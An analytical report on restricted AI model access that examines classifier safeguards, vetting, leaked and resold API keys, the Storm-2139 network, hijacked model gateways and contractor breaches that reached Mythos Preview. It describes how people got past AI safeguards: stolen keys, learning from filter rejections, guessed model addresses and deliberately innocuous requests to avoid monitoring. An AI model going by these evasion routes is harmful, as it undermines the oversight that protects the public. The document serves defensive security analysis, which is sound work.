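Anthropic relies on classifiers alone to separate the public Fable 5 from the restricted Mythos 5, since the two have the same weights. In Anthropic's published results, Fable 5 performs only about as well on cyber tests as Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that takes over when a classifier triggers, while Mythos 5 scores far higher at developing exploits.

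A member of the public who got past Fable 5's classifiers could use the same abilities as a partner. Anthropic's tests suggested that the cyber safeguards were extremely difficult, but not impossible, to break. Anthropic also judged that the model without safeguards could give well-resourced attackers significant help with chemical or biological weapons. A safety case for this model needs evidence both that the classifiers hold up against the public and that vetting works for the people who do not face them.

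### When a small group poses more risk than a large one

The expected harm from misuse by a group of users can be estimated as a product:

> **Expected harm = number of users × share who attempt misuse × chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards × harm per success**

A small group with loose safeguards poses more risk than a large group with tight ones if the weaker safeguards and greater harm per success together outweigh the reduction in the number of people attempting misuse.

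By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed about 63 times as large a share of advanced requests as the default model. If each success caused the same harm, the approved group would be safer than users of the default model only if fewer than one sixty-third as many of its members attempted misuse.

Suppose that a million members of the public use the default model, one in 10,000 attempts an attack, and 1.5 of those 100 attackers succeed on average. Suppose also that 20,000 approved users have the looser model and attempt attacks at the same rate. Two of them attempt an attack and 1.9 succeed on average, so the approved group does more harm than the public although it is a fiftieth of the size. If vetting halves the share of attackers, the expected number of successes falls to 0.95 and the approved group does less harm than the public. But approved users may also know their targets better,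 and if each of their successes does twice as much harm, the approved group again does more harm.

The user numbers and attack rates here are invented, and the completion rates only roughly indicate how well safeguards resist attack. OpenAI measured responses to a set of requests, whereas a determined attacker rephrases and tries again. If each attempt had an independent 1.5% chance of success, 46 attempts would give about a 50% chance of at least one success, and the looser model would be about twice as easy to misuse instead of 63 times as easy. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer that monitors its traffic can close an account long before the 46th attempt. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how quickly the developer reacts to suspicious requests from the public.

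Anthropic and OpenAI also run their public and restricted versions at the same time. Any harm Mythos 5 users do adds to the harm Fable 5 users do, so a developer cannot justify loose safeguards for partners just by showing that the public release is riskier.

### Whom vetting can screen out

Vetting works well against people who want to stay anonymous. Someone who would try an attack out of curiosity, or because it takes five minutes, is unlikely to prove their identity, describe their work and accept monitoring first. Vetting also turns away applicants with no plausible professional need. These people may make up most of the would-be misusers among the public, in which case even a simple identity check removes a lot of risk. Vetting is less effective against a criminal group or government agency that can supply a convincing false identity.

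An applicant who is honest when vetted may also decide to misuse their access later. A security tester who passes every check in March may be in debt or angry with an employer by September. Identity checks and reviews of purpose can't reveal an intention that doesn't exist yet, and the threat of being traced does little to stop someone who no longer cares about getting caught.

An approved user's colleague may never have been vetted. Daybreak's API permission belongs to a project, and software uses it by presenting that project's key. OpenAI lets administrators restrict access by role and project, but it relies on the customer to do this well and to keep the key from unauthorized people. Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys, physical devices that confirm a login. These protect better against remote password theft than against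 a colleague using a computer that is already logged in.

The partner programme adds a layer of people between OpenAI and the work done with its models. In August, OpenAI let 16 security companies and consultancies, including Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike, use its cyber models in their services to customers. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), access to the models stays with the approved partner. This limits the number of account holders, and professional testers may well be more careful than their customers. But these testers routinely attack other organisations' systems with permission, so an unauthorised attack by one of them could look much like their normal use of the models.

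Training the model to question its instructions may catch some of these cases. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope a researcher sets, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reported that OpenAI also trained the model to be more cautious about users' intent. This training should reduce damage from a model acting outside its task, but it offers less protection against users who lie about which systems they are allowed to attack.

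### The record of pathogen screening

The US Select Agent Program, which controls who may work with dangerous pathogens and toxins, has dealt with the same problem for much longer. It grew out of a 1996 law that regulated transfers of listed agents between laboratories but did not require a laboratory to register if it only kept such agents.

In September and October 2001, letters containing anthrax spores reached news organisations and the offices of two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Fort Detrick, Maryland, who had worked on anthrax vaccines for years and looked after the flask that investigators identified as the source. Ivins died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors brought charges, so no court tested the evidence. A National Research Council committee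 found in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was the kind of person a trusted-access programme would approve, because he was a qualified expert at a reputable institution with a legitimate reason to use the material.

Congress tightened the rules soon after the letters. The Patriot Act of 2001 barred certain people, including fugitives and those convicted of serious crimes, from possessing the listed agents. A 2002 law made laboratories register the agents they held and required the FBI to check everyone with access against government databases. Approval now lasts at most three years.

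Database checks like these would probably not have stopped Ivins, who had no criminal record. A panel of behavioural experts later found that his psychiatric history contained warnings that the army could have discovered. Under rules that took effect in 2013, laboratories holding the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, must assess people's suitability before giving them access and keep assessing it afterwards. They must also have a way for staff to report concerns about themselves and their colleagues.

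No comparable attack from an approved US laboratory is publicly known since 2001. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the screening works, because such attacks were very rare before it too. If they happened once every 30 years on average, the chance of seeing none in 25 years would be 43% even if the screening had no effect.

AI companies could copy the fixed renewal date and the duty to watch for changes in behaviour. The insider controls in OpenAI's biology terms already resemble that duty. Other parts of the comparison do not hold, and the differences make AI access easier to control in some ways and harder in others. A developer can record every request to a model, whereas a scientist can remove a tiny sample and grow more from it without leaving a trace. But using a pathogen as a weapon takes laboratory skill and physical access, while an approved Daybreak user can work from home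 and copy an exploit in seconds. A company can buy a background check but cannot search the FBI's records itself, although the top tier of Anthropic's verification programme does involve the US government. Most importantly, people apply to trusted-access programmes to get looser safeguards, whereas a laboratory does not relax its physical containment for scientists who pass screening.

### The case for wider access and who is left out

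When OpenAI launched the Blue and Red tiers, it acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry more risk of misuse and misalignment, but argued that defenders needed them before attackers used similar tools on a large scale. It thinks the risk depends on the user and the use as well as the model. It does not consider it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wants clear, objective criteria that it can increasingly apply automatically.

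Ordinary safeguards get in defenders' way. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI had recognised a similar problem for biologists in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, an earlier scheme for selected institutions. Loosening safeguards can have large benefits. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in the kernel of a popular operating system, the core that controls the machine, and each flaw could give an attacker greater privileges. It also found two flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and Google issued a fix after OpenAI reported them. A safety case that counts only misuse would leave out the attacks that such repairs prevent.

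One objection is that developers still decide who gets to defend themselves. OpenAI's criteria include an applicant's value to the wider security community, which is hard to judge objectively and favours well-known organisations. Independent researchers cannot apply for Red. A small hospital or local water company may have valuable systems to protect but nobody with the time or expertise to apply.

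Smaller countries have even less say over who gets access. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that only organisations approved by the US government could use GPT-5.6 when OpenAI first previewed it. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a GPT-Rosalind plan specifically for US university laboratories, which can now apply. The US order that led Anthropic to switch off its models in June showed that foreign defenders can lose access overnight for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

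OpenAI has answered part of this objection with funding. In September it committed $1 billion under *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* to subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services in the United States and abroad. Later that month it opened Daybreak to Ukraine to help protect civilian infrastructure. *'Ukraine is already on the front line'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the country's national computer emergency team handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025. The partner programme can also bring the models' findings to organisations that would struggle to use the models directly. These measures widen access, but countries and organisations still depend on OpenAI choosing to include them.

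Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that independent bodies set the tiers and conditions of access, and that national safety institutes apply them within their own countries. A defender whose application was refused by a company could then turn to another body. The proposal would not make an approved user's future conduct easier to predict, and admitting more people would mean more accounts to monitor.

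## Stolen keys, resold accounts and false identities

However carefully a developer vets a customer, its servers usually check only an API key when a request arrives. If the key is valid, they treat the sender as the customer, so anyone who has the key can use the customer's access.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes the keys to its Azure OpenAI Service as strings of 52 random numbers and letters. A key is practically impossible to guess, since there are more than 10^80 such strings, but anyone who sees one can copy it. Microsoft also offers a login tied to the user's identity and recommends it for working systems, but keys are the default for most Azure services.

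### How keys get out and how owners cancel them

Customers leak many keys by accident. A programmer may put a key in a program while testing it, then publish the code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, without removing the key. *How Bad Can It Git?*, by Meli, McNiece and Reaves, examined billions of GitHub files and described such leaks as frequent. Thieves search GitHub, websites and mobile apps for keys. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys and passwords.

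Other thieves break into customers' systems or trick customers into installing malware. One group sold cheap access to Claude, secretly passed the buyers' requests to a different model, and stole the buyers' Anthropic logins. Brokers sell stolen access to fraudulent resellers, who use each key until its allowance runs out and switch to another. A thief can also run attacks with a stolen key, and the provider then bills the owner and records the attacks under the owner's account. In the break-ins that Anthropic investigated, thieves took the keys from customers and never got into Anthropic's own systems. A developer can therefore lose control of who uses its model even if its own systems are secure.

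The owner can cancel and replace a leaked key, and the provider can disable it or suspend the account. Either step stops further requests, but only after somebody notices the leak and tells a person who can act on it. Replacing the key is also not enough if malware is still on the owner's computer. The malware that Anthropic studied kept collecting new logins after victims had reset the old ones.

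### How many keys leak and how long they work

The best available count of leaked credentials comes from *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding them. GitGuardian detected 28.6 million new secrets, such as passwords and keys, in public GitHub code in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Leaked secrets for AI services rose 81%, to 1,275,105. GitHub tries to stop programmers from publishing keys, but GitGuardian found that keys from newer companies were much more likely to get past this check.

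Many leaked secrets do not work. According to Passwork's *The state of secrets sprawl in 2026*, GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in settings files that connect AI tools to other systems, and confirmed that 8.8% were valid at the time. If the same share held for all the leaked AI-service secrets, about 112,000 would have worked. The true share could be higher, because automatic checks cannot verify every kind of secret.

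Leaked keys that do work can last for years. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. The figure had been nearly 70% a year earlier, so only about one in twelve of the credentials that worked then had since stopped working. This sample covers every kind of credential, and GitGuardian has a commercial interest in alarming figures. A company approved for a restricted model probably looks after its keys better than the average programmer. Still, developers cannot count on owners to cancel leaked keys promptly.

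### The Storm-2139 network

The best-documented case of resale involved Azure OpenAI, a "Limited Access" service whose customers had to meet Microsoft's eligibility criteria. In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that somebody was using customers' keys to generate prohibited images. It traced the activity to a network it calls Storm-2139, whose members used keys stolen from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

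Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into people who wrote the tools, people who supplied them to customers, often at several prices, and people who used them to make harmful images. Many of the images were sexual pictures of celebrities made without their consent. Microsoft counted thousands of harmful images in its filing. Users needed no technical skill, because they typed descriptions into a simple page and the tools sent their requests to Azure with a stolen key attached.

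The network also got around safeguards meant to limit what a stolen key could do. Microsoft had designed the service to send content only to an address the customer had chosen, but the network's software could redirect it. The software also showed when Microsoft's filters had rejected a request, which helped the network learn how to get past them. An attacker can make many attempts with stolen keys because any suspension falls on the customer who owns the key.

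Microsoft sued ten unidentified people on 19 December 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. A court order let the company seize a website their network relied on. On 27 February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the matter to criminal investigators.

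Nearly five months passed between the discovery and the lawsuit. It is unclear how long the network had been operating before then, or how large it was. An email to Microsoft's lawyers described a proxy, a server that relays requests, with more than 3,500 users. But suspected members were writing to the lawyers to blame one another, so the email is weak evidence of the network's size. Microsoft believes the thieves collected keys from public sources, but told the court it did not know exactly how they had obtained all of them.

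### The exposed xAI keys

Two leaks at Elon Musk's company xAI in 2025 show that a key can also expose models meant only for a developer's own staff. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported on 1 May that a member of xAI's technical staff had published a key on GitHub. The key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models. Some were unreleased versions of xAI's chatbot Grok, and others appeared to have been trained on data from Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla.

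GitGuardian had alerted the employee on 2 March, but apparently nobody acted on the warning, and the key still worked 59 days later, on 30 April. GitGuardian then contacted xAI's security team, which told it to use the company's programme for reporting flaws. The code containing the key disappeared from GitHub within hours. KrebsOnSecurity reported no misuse of the key, though anyone who found it could have used the models.

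In July another xAI key leaked, this time through someone outside the company. KrebsOnSecurity reported that an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had published the key, which gave access to more than four dozen xAI models.

### Hijacked models

Attackers can sometimes use an AI model without a key. Some companies run a model on their own server and leave it open to the internet. Others set up a gateway, a server that holds the company's keys and forwards employees' requests to a commercial model. If a company leaves its gateway open, strangers can use the commercial model without seeing the keys.

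In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec caught an automated attacker using a decoy disguised as an unprotected AI service. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, describes instructions for the hijacked model to find new targets, steal their data and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The operation could run for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The attacker would have used the hijacked model to plan all of it, while the model's owner would have paid for the computing and the attacker would have avoided being banned by a provider.

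Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses. Most were attempts to find out which models were available, use stolen keys or find exposed settings files. These requests show demand for free access, but not how many real models attackers have hijacked. Many of the addresses behind such counts may never try to use a model. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports that fourteen decoys attracted 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks, but only about 6% of the addresses, or roughly 680, ever asked a model to generate anything.

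How much an open server threatens restricted deployment depends on which model it exposes. Attackers who hijack a model with published weights get free computing power, but they could already have downloaded the model itself. An open gateway at an approved organisation would be much worse, because it could give a stranger access to the restricted model with the organisation's loosened safeguards.

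### Resold accounts and false identities

Some people who cannot get an account in their own name use someone else's. In one of Anthropic's cases, a single account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them took about an hour to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The activity would have looked like one person's work from the account's records alone.

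Banning accounts often works only briefly. In May 2026 Anthropic closed the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. The platform's users kept reaching Claude through companies with zero data retention agreements, so Anthropic could not see the content of their requests.

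Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return, but they do not guarantee that the person who passed the check is the one using the account. A Russian-speaking criminal group that Anthropic investigated sent victims to fake verification websites, where they completed a genuine identity check, and then took over their verified sessions. Anthropic did not report that the group had used this trick to enter a trusted-access programme, but a programme that checked identity only at sign-up would be vulnerable to it. Checking again when an account's behaviour changes would help. Anthropic can already require proof of identity when an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail.

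### No known malicious use of Mythos

One finding, however, favours restriction. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models in seven areas, including hacking, fraud and biological research. It found no misuse of Fable or Mythos apart from one attempt to distil Fable.

People without approval did reach Mythos Preview in 2026, so the finding does not mean that nobody got in. The count is also incomplete, because Anthropic chose to describe its most notable and novel cases. And the newer models had less time to be misused. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models were available throughout the nine months, while outside partners had Mythos Preview for less than five. The public could use Fable 5 for three days in June, before the government order, and then for about two months from the end of June.

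#### Too few users to tell

With so few users, an absence of cases says little about how trustworthy they are. Suppose that 200 organisations had access to Mythos and that Anthropic was certain to detect any misuse. If 1.5% of them misused the model, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding no cases:

> **(1 − 0.015)^200 ≈ 0.05**

So, at 95% confidence, the finding is consistent with up to 1.5% of approved organisations misusing the model. If Anthropic detected only half of cases, that limit would rise to about 3%. The public's rate of misuse is probably far lower than either figure, so the finding does not show that vetted organisations are safer than ordinary users. It is better evidence that the total number of cases was small, which is one aim of restriction.

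#### Classifiers and weaker models

Anyone could use Fable, so restricted access cannot explain its result. Blocking classifiers are a more likely reason. The Chinese company Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities but gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. It switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because its employees thought these had weaker protection. A researcher working on dangerous bird flu used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on stronger models block such work. Anthropic judged that these weaker models gave limited help, so the classifiers had lowered the risk without any vetting of users.

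Anthropic credits safeguards that greatly reduce the model's ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks, but this description fits Fable better than Mythos 5, which partners got without the cyber safeguards. For Mythos, a more plausible explanation is that access was restricted and many attackers did not need the model. A hacktivist working alone with stolen keys to Anthropic's less capable models got into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations.

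Anthropic's biology cases also support vetting users, because a classifier cannot distinguish a scientist studying a toxin to develop a painkiller from one studying it to build a weapon. Anthropic concluded that "trusted user programs" were the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities.

#### Misuse that Anthropic may have missed

Stolen keys can make misuse hard to detect. The hacktivist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, and its software mixed the attacker's requests with those of the keys' owners. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used another stolen key for about three weeks. Detection could take even longer if the key belonged to a security tester, whose normal work looks like an attack.

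Anthropic should be able to monitor Mythos more closely than its other models, since it records all Mythos 5 traffic and has far fewer organisations to watch. But it has not shown how often this monitoring catches an intruder. It could test this by having a tester use a partner's key without warning the staff who monitor the traffic, and recording how long they take to notice.

#### A failed attempt to reach an unreleased model

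A failed attempt is stronger evidence than an absence of cases. The group that captured identity checks also wanted a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. After stealing several providers' keys from one AI vendor, it attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. It tried more than a dozen routes to the unreleased model, and all failed.

Here a capable and determined attacker had working keys to Anthropic's other models and still could not reach the restricted one. This suggests that limiting which accounts can use a model gives real protection even when thieves have many ordinary keys. But the evidence comes from one group, and Anthropic could study the attempt only because it had noticed the group, so the same record would not include an intruder who reached the restricted model undetected.

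### Credential safeguards

Four measures make a stolen key much less useful, either by having the service check something besides the key or by making the key expire soon.

- **Hardware-bound credentials** keep the secret inside a physical device, such as a USB security key, so that a thief cannot copy it from a file.
- **Network allow-lists** make the service reject requests that do not come from the customer's approved internet addresses.
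- **Spending limits** cap how much anyone can use an account in a given period.
- **Short-lived keys** expire automatically after hours or days, even if nobody notices that they have leaked.

How much each measure helps depends on how an outsider gets access.

| Measure | Key copied from published code | Attacker inside the customer's systems | Customer who resells access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware-bound credential | Useless without the device | Attacker may use a session that is already open | Customer can forward buyers' requests |
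| Network allow-list | Useless from other addresses | Requests come from an approved address | Customer can forward requests through an approved address |
| Spending limit | Limits the amount of misuse | Limits the amount of misuse | Limits the number of buyers |
| Short-lived key | Useless once it expires | Attacker can take the next key | Customer can keep renewing it |

Allow-lists and short-lived keys would deal with most accidental leaks. Suppose a restricted programme has 1,000 keys and 1% of them leak each year. If each leaked key works for 59 days, as xAI's did at least, outsiders get 590 days of access a year, and one or two leaked keys are working on an average day. If keys expire after one day, the total falls to at most 10 days a year. The number of keys and the leak rate are invented, but the proportional reduction does not depend on them. However, a day is still long enough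 for a prepared attacker. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals went from a stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

Spending limits protect the customer's finances more than they improve safety. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* warned in November 2026 that a hijacked account can run up a $100,000 bill in minutes. A limit would stop that, and reaching it unexpectedly might reveal the theft. But a single working exploit can cost little to produce and still do great harm, so a limit high enough for an approved security team's normal work may not prevent the most serious misuse.

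Restricted programmes are known to use some of these measures. OpenAI's allow-list for GPT-6 Cyber is a real barrier to anyone who finds a key in published code. OpenAI also requires individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys, which protect the login. But malware can still steal the session token, a temporary pass that keeps a user logged in, and Anthropic found thieves doing this. Hardware keys also don't protect a separate API key that the user's software uses.

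The protection Anthropic's security requirements for its June partners give against key theft depends on what they cover. A safety case that relies on a short list of approved customers should state how long their keys last, where they can be used, and how quickly staff can cancel all of them. It also has to account for attackers inside an approved customer's systems, where the measures in the table give the least protection.

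## Failures in partner, vendor and contractor systems

People who work for an organisation with access to a restricted model can reach it without stealing a key or inventing an identity. Developers seldom run such a model entirely by themselves. Cloud companies host it, customers connect it to their own software, outside evaluators test it, and data-labelling vendors hire people to rate its answers. Each organisation picks its own staff and controls some of its own settings. Three access-control failures at Anthropic became public in 2026, and all involved people who worked for its contractors or vendors.

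### Who else handles a restricted model

A cloud host may decide who can use a developer's models. In the Storm-2139 case, Microsoft ran OpenAI's models on its own service, issued the access keys and investigated their theft. Customers then decide which of their employees and programs can use the account, and the developer may never learn those employees' names.

Evaluators often get deeper access than customers do. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes a growing group of organisations that test models for developers. METR measures how well models carry out substantial general tasks, Apollo Research looks for models that secretly pursue their own goals, and Irregular specialises in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Black-box access only lets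 an evaluator send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access includes the weights, training data and developer's documents.

Evaluators usually test a model before its release, when the developer knows least about it. They may also need a version without the normal safeguards, because testing a model behind a blocking classifier partly measures the classifier. But cutting off their access would make jailbreaks harder to find. The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), based on Anthropic's account, that the UK institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods.

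Labelling vendors supply far more people than partner organisations do. Developers train models partly on human feedback: people compare a model's answers, correct them, or try to provoke bad ones so that the developer can train the model to avoid them. Vendors recruit and manage these workers, who numbered about 50,000 at Anthropic in under a year, while the company was giving Mythos Preview to at most a few hundred partner organisations.

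Even careful organisations add up to a large risk when there are many of them. Suppose a developer shares a model with 200 organisations, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use it. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

> **1 − (1 − 0.01)^200 ≈ 0.87**

The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows why a developer cannot judge its partners one at a time. Even if every partner passes a reasonable security review, the developer should still expect an intruder within the year.

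### The group that used Mythos Preview from launch day

Bloomberg reported on 21 April 2026 that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. The forum's members looked for information about unreleased AI models. One of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and had permission to use some of Anthropic's models in that job. The group used this access and guessed the new model's online address from the format Anthropic had used for other models. Details of the format had leaked in an earlier data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI.

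Bloomberg's source supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration. The source said the group used the model regularly but, to avoid attracting attention, kept to tasks such as building simple websites and stayed away from cybersecurity. Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that environment or affected its own systems. Its statement did not cover how many people had got in, how they had done it or what they had used the model for.

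If Bloomberg's account is right, Anthropic's servers verified that the contractor's access was genuine (authentication) but did not check whether it covered this particular model (authorisation). Without authorisation, the only remaining barrier is that outsiders don't know the model's address, which they can guess if addresses follow a known pattern.

The criminals who used stolen keys to look for an unreleased Claude model never reached it, while a few hobbyists got into Mythos Preview on its first day. The hobbyists were probably less skilled, but one of them already had a contractor's access permissions. A safety case that cites the criminals' failure as evidence that restriction works should therefore limit the claim to outside attackers.

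The group was also harder to detect because of the tasks it chose. Anthropic's classifiers for Mythos Preview flagged suspicious cybersecurity requests, and a request for a simple website is not suspicious. To detect an intruder who makes only harmless requests, a developer has to notice that the account should not be using the model. Anthropic's statement referred to a report of access and did not indicate that its own monitoring had found the group first.

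### The contractor key that reached Mythos Preview

Anthropic disclosed a second case in August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an outsider alerted the company in April to a problem on its human-feedback platforms, where vendors' staff rate and test models. Anthropic investigated and found that a small number of labelling vendors' staff had obtained an API key through a flaw and used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview.

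The route stayed open for several weeks, and the contractors could reach Mythos Preview through it for about two of them. During that time the model ran without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic had kept those classifiers on for its approved Glasswing partners, so the contractors reached a less protected version than those partners did.

Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day, but the contractors had already been able to use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Ninety minutes is less than half a percent of two weeks, so even an instant response would have left the total exposure almost unchanged. Earlier detection would have reduced it substantially, but in this case detection depended on somebody outside the company choosing to speak up.

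The logs for this traffic survived, and Anthropic reviewed them and judged the risk to be low. The blogger thezvi agreed that the contractors were unlikely to have worked on biological weapons, but worried much more about distillation. A contractor collecting answers for distillation would send ordinary-looking requests, which a search for weapons content would not find.

This case and the one Bloomberg reported may be a single event that two parties described differently, or two separate failures. Both involved contractors and Mythos Preview, both came to light in April, and the two weeks of exposure match the time between the model's launch and Bloomberg's story. But Bloomberg described a guessed address, while Anthropic described a flaw that yielded a key. Neither The Next Web nor thezvi connects the two cases. Anyone estimating how often restriction fails should calculate it with the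 cases counted as one failure and again as two.

### Eleven months without classifiers

The largest failure affected Anthropic's public models as well as its restricted ones. In May 2025 Anthropic began releasing models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. A version without the classifiers is a restricted product, which the company intends only for people with a good reason to need it. But until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the human-feedback platforms. Those platforms were open to about 50,000 people, who had around 133 million exchanges with the models.

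The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers events up to 15 July, describes the gap. It arose because traffic on the platforms carried a flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The flag turned off both blocking and logging, so the traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Monitoring exists partly to catch what a classifier misses, but the flag disabled both (an example of common-cause failure). Staff could find the problem afterwards only by going back to the raw conversation transcripts.

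Most of these people could have used the gap if they had known about it, because the vast majority could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. They had been vetted by outside vendors, not by Anthropic. Anthropic wrote that many of the vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", its term for people with limited resources who want a known chemical or biological weapon. It added in a footnote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, for instance as a red-teamer.

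The vendors' weak screening mattered because the classifiers were off, which was Anthropic's own mistake. Had they been on, a badly vetted contractor would have had about the same access as any member of the public. Instead, the vendor's hiring process became the main barrier between a stranger and an unfiltered model, though nobody had designed it for that purpose. A developer would not discover this problem by asking vendors only whether they follow their own hiring rules.

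The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among the protections for the company's stronger models. The policy was sound, and Anthropic may well have applied it to every customer who asked for an exemption, but at the time tens of thousands of people had the same exemption without asking for it.

### What the retrospective review could find

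After discovering the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams, who used the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them. Red-teaming exercises accounted for 378 of the remaining 440, leaving 62 from other sources.

| Origin of flagged transcripts | Number | Read in full by staff |
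|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| All other use | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read. They identified a handful of conversations as potentially dual-use, meaning the information could be used for either legitimate research or a weapon. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

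The review is good evidence about ordinary contractors. Sonnet 5 checked all the messages, and staff read every flagged transcript without an obvious innocent explanation. If contractors had often asked plainly for help with pathogens while doing unrelated work, the review would very probably have found them. Sixty-two transcripts is very few compared with 133 million exchanges.

The transcript review is weaker evidence about the person Anthropic was most worried about, a malicious applicant who takes a red-teaming job. Such a person would have been paid to send dangerous requests, and those transcripts would have been among the 378 that staff mostly did not read. Finding no misuse in a random 30 of them is consistent, at 95% confidence, with as many as 34 cases in the whole group. So many cases are implausible because these attackers are rare, but the sample adds little further evidence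 against them. Reading the other 348 transcripts would have been a modest job for a company of Anthropic's size.

The design also depended on what Sonnet 5 recognised as harmful. It reviewed the contractors' side of each conversation, where a knowledgeable person can split a dangerous project into questions that each look like routine laboratory work. Anthropic had prompted it to look for biology, so a clean result is no evidence about hacking or distillation.

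Anthropic's point about short conversations assumes that sustained help from a model raises the risk more than a single exchange does. Thezvi accepted this in general but objected that someone building a weapon may be stuck on one or two problems, so a single good answer could matter a great deal. They could both be right, because a novice who needs help with everything would leave a long record, while a trained biologist missing one step would leave a short one.

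The models' abilities put some limit on the possible harm. In February Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, knew a great deal about biology and chemistry but could not help novices enough for them to develop novel weapons. The August report cites a study of 2025 models that measured a 1.42-fold uplift, or improvement in what people could do with AI compared with without it. Thezvi found an effect of that size much less worrying than a tenfold one, or than a model that lets people do something they could not do before. A similar gap would be more dangerous with late-2026 models.

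### The corrected rating

Anthropic's February report, published while the gap was still open, rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In its August report, Anthropic says the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" and changes the February rating to low. It separately raises its risk rating for misaligned models from very low to low, citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

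It is hard to tell how large the correction is because, as Thezvi pointed out, the labels "very low", "low" and "medium" seem to have no strict definitions. A rough calculation shows why Anthropic could reasonably move the rating by a step even though it found no misuse. If one person in a million would try to build a biological weapon given an unfiltered model, a random group of 50,000 would have about a 5% chance of including such a person. The rate is invented, and the true chance could be higher, because somebody who wanted an unfiltered model could apply for the work. Most such people would fail, but the harm from a success could be enormous. Anthropic notes in the August report that even a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage.

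The original mistake was in the scope of the assessment. In February Anthropic described bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who find flaws), red-teaming and searches for widely available jailbreaks. These test whether people can defeat a classifier where it is running, but not whether it is running everywhere, and even an unbreakable classifier gives no protection on a platform where it is switched off. Thezvi concluded from this that if somebody claimed to have got past Anthropic's classifiers, there was a good chance that they had avoided the classifiers rather than defeated them.

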